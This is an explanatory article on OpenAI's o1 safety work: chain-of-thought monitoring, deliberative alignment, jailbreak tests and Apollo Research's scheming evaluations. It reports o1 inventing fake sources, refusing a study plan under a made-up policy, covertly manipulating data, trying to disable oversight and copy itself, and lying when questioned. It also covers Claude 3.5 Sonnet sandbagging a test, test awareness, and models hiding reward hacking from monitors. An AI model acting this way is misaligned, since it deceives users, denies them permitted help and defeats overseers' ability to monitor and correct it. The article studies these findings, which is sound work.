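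Some people who worry about deceptive AI were pleased that OpenAI did not train the chain of thought to obey its content policy. This was one LessWrong commenter's favourite detail, because the commenter thought it left the model with no incentive to hide deceptive thoughts. The commenter expected a model beyond human level to work out how to hide them anyway, but thought people would probably get some warning first.

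Another commenter noticed an apparent contradiction in the launch post. OpenAI refused to train policy compliance onto the chain of thought, but it also wrote that it had taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them, and that integrating its policies into the chain of thought had made the model more robust. Others guessed that the model had learned the rules and could discuss them, but that OpenAI had not trained on the content of that discussion. This was about half right, according to the method that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described that December in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). They did shape the content at first, by training the model on example chains of thought that referred to the safety rules. During the reinforcement learning that followed, they hid the chain of thought from the model that scored the answers for safety, so that it could not reward reasoning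 for looking good.

### The first monitoring trial

OpenAI also tried out the monitoring that it had given as a reason for hiding the text. It told GPT-4o to read o1-preview's chains of thought and answers and look for deception, which it defined as knowingly giving a user false information or leaving out something crucial. The prompts imitated ChatGPT conversations but did not come from real users. For the full o1, OpenAI published new results in the December system card:

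| | September card | December card |
|---|---|---|
| Responses checked | 102,443 | 102,443 |
| Flagged as deceptive | 811 (0.79%) | 180 (0.17%) |
| – intentional hallucinations | 389 | 43 |
| – unintentional hallucinations | 183 | not listed |
| – overconfident answers | 18 | not listed |
| – hallucinated policies | not listed | 91 |
| – other | 221 | 46 |

An "intentional hallucination" is an invented answer where the chain of thought shows some sign that the model recognised it as invented. Most of these cases involved references. In one, a user discussing brownie recipes asked for more sources. o1-preview wrote in its chain of thought that it could not retrieve real web addresses and so should format plausible ones, then gave the user a dozen sources that did not exist. OpenAI found no case in which the model had deceived a user for any reason other than to satisfy the request.

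About half of the responses flagged in September were not deceptive even by OpenAI's definition. Of these, 183 were unintentional hallucinations, and 221 were "other" cases, mostly harmless ones such as answers cut off because they were too long. The remaining 407 flagged responses made up 0.4% of all responses.

It is harder to know how much the monitor missed. OpenAI reported that it was 92% accurate on a small set of deceptive and non-deceptive examples. Accuracy combines two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. If d is the share of deceptive examples in the set, then

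accuracy = d × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − d) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

With a false-alarm rate of 8%, the monitor would have flagged about 8,200 of the 102,443 responses even if all of them had been honest. It flagged 811, so its false-alarm rate in the trial must have been below about 1%, assuming that nearly all the responses were honest. The 92% figure from the small set therefore does not apply to the trial. The honest examples in the small set may have been unusually difficult, or most of the errors may have been misses. If all the errors were misses, the monitor missed 16% of the deceptive examples if half the set was deceptive, or 40% if only a fifth was. OpenAI published neither the make-up of the set nor the separate error rates, so outsiders cannot work out how much deception the monitor missed.

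The drop from 0.79% to 0.17% is also hard to interpret. OpenAI attributed the December figure to o1, but the sentence before it still describes the responses as o1-preview's, and the total is the same as September's. OpenAI may have run o1 on the old prompts and forgotten to update the sentence. It had tested the monitor's accuracy only on o1-preview's output, and the categories had also changed. Half of the December flags came from policies that o1 had made up. In one case, it refused to help with a study plan for a Chinese university because it had decided this would be academic "doping". OpenAI did not consider this deception as such. Intentional hallucinations fell from 389 to 43, which probably reflects a real improvement if the responses did come from o1.

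### Can a monitor trust what the model writes?

This kind of monitor can catch only what leaves a trace in the text. OpenAI said that whether chains of thought accurately reflect a model's thinking was an open research question, and warned that they might not be fully legible and faithful "in the future or even now".

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint led a model to switch to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

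A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it is less able to complete a long task that way. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a hard problem forces a model to write down its intermediate results. Plans that need many steps, which worry safety researchers most, are therefore more likely to show up in the text.

OpenAI's own 2025 results support this. In *CoT Monitoring*, its researchers used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable reasoning model, of the same kind as o3-mini, for reward hacking on programming tasks. Reading the model's chain of thought could be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The chain of thought can therefore be the best evidence available even when it is incomplete. It also matters that a weaker model could do the monitoring, because the developers of the most capable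 model will not have a stronger one to monitor it.

### What happens when developers train on it

OpenAI's researchers also tried penalising the model whenever a monitor recognised cheating in its chain of thought. A small amount of this training made the model more capable and better behaved, but with more of it the model learned to hide its intentions in the chain of thought and went on cheating. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, called this *The Most Forbidden Technique*. His rule is to train only on the model's final output, and never on the methods used to find out whether it is misbehaving, because that teaches the model to defeat them.

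Google later ran a similar experiment by accident, described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause.

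The run was small and did not contribute to any product, and at the end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks. But anyone watching only the wording would have thought the problem was shrinking while it was growing. This is good evidence for the part of OpenAI's 2024 argument about leaving the chain of thought untrained, but it has no bearing on whether users should see the text.

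Cheng also pointed to CoTControl, a newer benchmark of how well models can control their chains of thought. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on it than any current model, but nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark did not exist yet. A model with strong control over its chain of thought might be able to keep a plan out of its written reasoning without being trained to.

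### Reasoning outside the text

In July 2025, researchers from several leading laboratories and safety groups published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose subtitle calls this kind of monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity". They warned that future models might do more of their reasoning internally, in numbers that people cannot read. They asked developers to track how easy their models are to monitor and to report changes.

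The issue became urgent in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model would also make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique, recurrent depth, passes the model's internal results through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes the next token. The model can then do more work per token and needs to write out less of its reasoning.

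The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if the report was true, this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Red Alert* (2026) that the technique could make monitoring difficult or impossible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the company was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable (Kahn 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). Greenblatt and Pachocki had both signed the 2025 paper (Constantin 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning from users in 2024 partly so that its own staff could monitor it, but if The Information's report is right, there is now some reasoning that its staff cannot read either.

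## Safety tests in the system cards, including Apollo Research's deception results

OpenAI also wanted o1 to use its chain of thought to decide whether to answer a request. *Deliberative alignment* (2024), published the day OpenAI announced o3, explains how the company trained its reasoning models to recall its written safety rules and apply them before answering.

### Teaching o1 the safety rules

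Developers had usually taught models what to refuse through examples and ratings. Written rules guided the people or models that produced the ratings, but the model in training never saw the rules and had to infer them. OpenAI taught o1 the text of the rules in four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it a prompt, such as a request for illegal advice, together with the safety rules for that kind of request. Have it write a chain of thought that refers to the rules, and then an answer.
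3. Keep the examples that a second model, which can read the rules, scores highly. Delete the rules from the prompts and train the model on what remains. The model now has to recall the rules, because the prompt no longer contains them.
4. Run reinforcement learning, with the second model scoring the answers.

People do not have to write any of the answers, so OpenAI can generate training data for new rules automatically. In one example from OpenAI, a user disguised a request for payment methods police could not trace. o1 wrote in its chain of thought that the user was trying to trick it, compared the request with the rules and refused.

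*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits OpenAI with the first method of this kind for reasoning models and lists several later ones with a similar strategy. It also cites research in which training on much simpler reasoning made models about as safe, so lengthy deliberation may not be essential.

### Jailbreak tests and a contrary result

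A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model produce something it would normally refuse. StrongREJECT, an academic test, tries many known jailbreak techniques on each harmful request. OpenAI's score counts only the most effective 10% of techniques for each request, so a model can't make up for a serious weakness by resisting the easy attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest, OpenAI reported 0.84 for o1-preview and 0.22 for GPT-4o.

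A model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything, so OpenAI also tested harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). o1-preview answered 98% of these and GPT-4o 92%. On a difficult set of harmful requests, o1-preview responded safely 93% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. Because OpenAI compared whole models, these figures do not show how much of the gain came from deliberative alignment and how much from a more capable model.

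o1-preview did less well against attacks that adapted to its answers. In tests for the September system card, automated tools kept revising requests that the model had refused. o1-preview resisted them 44% of the time, and o1-mini only 15%.

For the full o1, OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, which runs an online arena where people compete to jailbreak models. There o1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o in two of three categories:

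| Successful attempts | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | about 3.5% | 6% |
| Harmful text and image prompts | 4% | 5% |
| Malicious code | 6% | 5% |

OpenAI explained that o1 gave longer and more detailed answers once someone had got past its refusals. For the first two categories, an attempt succeeded only if OpenAI's moderation software scored the answer as harmful enough, and more detail made that more likely. In a separate comparison, outside testers talked to both models without knowing which was which. Among the conversations that produced something unsafe, they judged o1 safer in 60% and GPT-4o safer in 28%. Where o1 seemed less safe, one common reason was the extra detail it gave in response to dangerous requests, which supports OpenAI's explanation.

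But the explanation is only a partial defence, since a more detailed harmful answer can do more harm. Unlike StrongREJECT, the arena let people invent new attacks, so it measured something different. The two rates may partly depend on who attacked each model and how hard they tried.

### Apollo's tests for scheming

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, examined o1-preview before its release in September. In one group of tests, Apollo strongly urged the model to pursue a goal such as economic growth, then let it find a file showing that its developers wanted something else. In one version, the model learned that its developers would deploy it only if it followed their goal. In the other, they had already deployed it and were hardly supervising it. In the first version, o1-preview sometimes followed the developers' goal and explained that this would let it pursue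 its own goal later.

According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that o1-preview had the basic capabilities needed for simple scheming that tends to be visible in the model's output. Apollo rated GPT-4o and o1-mini as weak on the same tests.

For the December system card, Apollo gave o1 tasks to carry out on its own in a computer environment. Transformer's *OpenAI's new model tried to avoid being shut down* describes a scenario in which Apollo told o1 to maximise the number of protected areas for endangered species and said that nothing else mattered. o1 then read a document in which the company in the scenario said it wanted short-term profits from extracting resources and would shut down and retrain an AI that did not put these first. o1 could adopt the company's goal, openly keep its own, or pretend to comply while working towards its own, and only the last counted as scheming.

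Apollo also ran tests in which it gave o1 a goal without urging the model to pursue it. The results, in per cent of runs, were:

| Behaviour | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o1, without urging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertly manipulated data | 0 | 26 | 19 | 6 |
| Tried to disable oversight | 0 | 4 | 5 | under 1 |
| Tried to copy itself | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In 37% of scenarios in another test, o1 followed its developers' goal when it believed they were evaluating it and switched to its own when it believed it had little oversight.

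o1 was not more likely than o1-preview to manipulate data, but it was much more persistent afterwards. When Apollo asked it about what it had done under urging, it denied it or invented an explanation in 98% to 100% of cases, depending on the behaviour. o1-preview did so in 71% of the data cases and in none of the others. The magazine TIME reported that o1 confessed about 20% of the time, which does not match the system card. Apollo may have counted its follow-up questions in more than one way, but either figure means that o1 usually lied.

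o1's attempts to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could not have succeeded because Apollo did not have them. What o1 tried to copy only appeared to be its weights.

### What the scheming results are worth

Apollo designed the scenarios so that scheming would be the best way for the model to reach its goal. The rates therefore show that o1 was able to scheme but do not measure how often it would in ordinary use. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wrote that Apollo did not claim the scenarios were realistic. Apollo thought catastrophic outcomes unlikely because o1 was not good enough at acting on its own, though its tests did not measure this directly.

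Apollo could not see o1's hidden reasoning, so it had to rely on short summaries that it prompted the model to write. This made it harder to tell whether the model had changed the data deliberately or by mistake.

Small changes in a prompt can also shift such results a lot. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, told TIME that in his experience such results are often wrong by 50% but not usually by 90%. By that estimate, a more careful test might have found data manipulation in 10% of runs instead of 19%, but probably not in 2%.

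A more basic objection is that o1 was following instructions. If someone tells a model that nothing else matters, it may reasonably conclude that the company's wishes don't matter either. The urging made data manipulation about three times as common, but it still happened in 6% of runs without urging, and o1 then lied about it in 95% of cases. In the urged runs, Apollo told o1 to achieve its goal but didn't tell it to deceive anyone. Transformer added that ordinary users will probably write similar prompts without bad intentions. Some people suggested that o1 was merely playing the part of an evil AI from fiction. Apollo replied that a model playing such a part could still cause real harm.

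Apollo found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could also scheme, although none of them was a reasoning model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its score on a maths test from 99% to 34% when a high score would have led developers to remove its mathematical abilities. o1 stood out because it schemed at least once in every scenario and rarely admitted it, whereas Llama and Claude 3 Opus confessed in over 80% of cases. Reasoning training may therefore have made o1 scheme more consistently.

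o1 tried to copy itself in 2% of runs when strongly urged to reach its goal, and never without urging, but much of the press coverage was more dramatic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT o1 model will try to escape* presented the behaviour as something o1 would do whenever it expected to be shut down, and Futurism wrote that o1 "lashed out" when it realised a more obedient model might replace it. Bowkett's *‘Scheming’ ChatGPT AI bot tried to stop itself being shut down* quoted the urging and Apollo's view of the risk, but only after several paragraphs about a chatbot that lied and tried to save itself. Transformer left out the urging at first, but its journalist added the context the next day and apologised.

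Some experts were also alarmed. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, called the results the closest thing he had seen to a smoking gun. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wanted much stronger tests of o1's ability to deceive. Neither view depends on the scenarios being realistic. Before 2024, concern about AI deception had been largely theoretical, and even a rare behaviour in an artificial test is a good reason to test more.

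### Later models

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Apollo found similar behaviour in newer models. They measured covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. Across more than 180 test environments, o3 took covert actions 13% of the time and the smaller o4-mini 8.7%. They also saw such behaviour in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The tests differed from the 2024 tests, so these rates do not show whether o3 schemed more than o1.

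They then tried to remedy this with deliberative alignment, training versions of o3 and o4-mini on a short set of rules that forbade covert actions and required the models to report any violations. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, to 0.4% for o3 and 0.3% for o4-mini. In conversations that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use, however, the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%.

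Part of the larger drop may have come from models recognising that they were being tested. The models took more covert actions when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested from the chains of thought, and fewer when the researchers added it. Both the anti-scheming training and ordinary reinforcement learning to improve the models' abilities had made them more aware of tests. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Hobbhahn, compared this to a hedge fund that teaches its traders about compliance but promotes them for profits, so that they learn to spot the tests and hide their violations.

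The same problem could affect Apollo's 2024 results. The artificial scenarios probably made scheming more common than in ordinary use, but if o1 sometimes suspected a test, it may have behaved better. Apollo could not check this because it could not see o1's reasoning. For the 2025 study, OpenAI gave Apollo limited access to the hidden chains of thought of o3 and o4-mini.

### Dangerous capabilities and OpenAI's ratings

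Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. It may release a model only if the risk after safety measures is medium or lower, and may continue developing it only if the risk is high or lower. It gave o1-preview and o1 the same ratings:

| Area | Rating |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Medium |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium |
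| Cybersecurity | Low |
| Model autonomy | Low |

The medium rating for weapons was mainly due to biology. OpenAI found that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It considered this risk limited because such experts already know a great deal, and it judged that non-experts would still lack the necessary laboratory skills. To test cybersecurity skills, OpenAI had models try to break into deliberately vulnerable systems and find hidden text. o1 solved 13% of the professional-level exercises with 12 attempts at each. When one such exercise was broken, a version of o1-preview without the final safety training got the answer by a route the exercise's designers had not intended, an example of reward hacking. OpenAI did not see this behaviour in o1.

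OpenAI described its results as a lower bound on what the model could do. METR, an outside nonprofit, received o1-preview on September 3 and stopped testing it on September 9. It found that o1-preview did not outperform the best public model it had tested, but it also could not confidently say how much more o1-preview might be able to do.

METR later tested an early checkpoint of o1 on tasks that require many steps, using a scaffold, which is software that lets a model use tools and act step by step. With a simple scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After METR adapted the scaffold, partly by adding a choice among six options at each step, o1 did about as well as people given two hours per task. METR estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because o1 used the tools incorrectly. At that rate, an agent that fails half of its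 attempts could succeed in as many as 85% if all the spurious failures were fixed. METR therefore did not treat its result as a good upper bound on o1's abilities.

The US and UK governments' AI Safety Institutes also tested o1 before its release. According to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, from the US standards agency NIST, o1 performed largely on a par with o1-preview, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, except in cryptography. It solved 45% of the US institute's 40 public cybersecurity challenges, including three cryptography challenges that no other model solved, while the next best model solved 35%. o1 did worse than the best other model on the UK institute's separate set of beginner-level cybersecurity tasks (36% against 46%) and on its software engineering tasks (50% against 67%).

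The version the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. They adapted their software to help it recover from errors, but warned that a version better at using tools might score higher. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) called their findings a preliminary and partial assessment of the model's capabilities. The results are evidence that the tested version was not far ahead of its rivals, but they are weaker evidence that the finished o1 was safe.

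### Which version of o1 did the testers use?

Readers of the December system card noticed that o1 often scored lower than o1-preview. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI had largely tested an earlier checkpoint. He thought this defeated the purpose of a system card, which should establish whether a model is safe before release. He also complained that OpenAI had not published results for o1 pro mode, and suspected that the tests of hacking and autonomy had failed to bring out the model's full abilities.

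An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon had already confirmed part of this. He wrote that OpenAI had run the Preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview in every meaningful way. He added that the tests were meant more to certify that a model was not dangerous than to show off its abilities. Mowshowitz took this to mean that OpenAI had checked a weaker model for dangerous capabilities and then released a stronger one.

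OpenAI had partly disclosed this in the card. It described the model as "near-final" in the section on the Preparedness tests, and said at the start of the section on safety challenges that the released model's scores might "vary slightly". But it labelled the results "o1", so most readers would have assumed they came from the released model.

On December 19, OpenAI added a section to the card listing which version each test used. It had used the released o1 for the refusal and jailbreak tests and for monitoring the chain of thought, but the near-final checkpoint for the Preparedness evaluations and the external tests, including Apollo's. Mowshowitz was therefore wrong to hope that the released o1 would do better on StrongREJECT than the version in the card, which had fallen behind o1-preview, because they were the same version. He was right that the Preparedness evaluations that determined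 the risk ratings had not used the released o1.

OpenAI said that the later changes were small improvements in following instructions and formats, so the earlier results still applied. Its September card gives some reason to doubt this, because o1-preview's success rate on high-school-level hacking exercises rose from 26.7% for a near-final version to 43.0% for the final one. Models also need to follow instructions and formats to use tools, and poor tool use had held o1 back in the tests by METR and the two governments. The September rise did not change o1-preview's low rating for cybersecurity, so the December ratings may well have been correct too, but OpenAI published no new scores to confirm them. It also released another improved version of o1 on December 17, which the December card does not cover.
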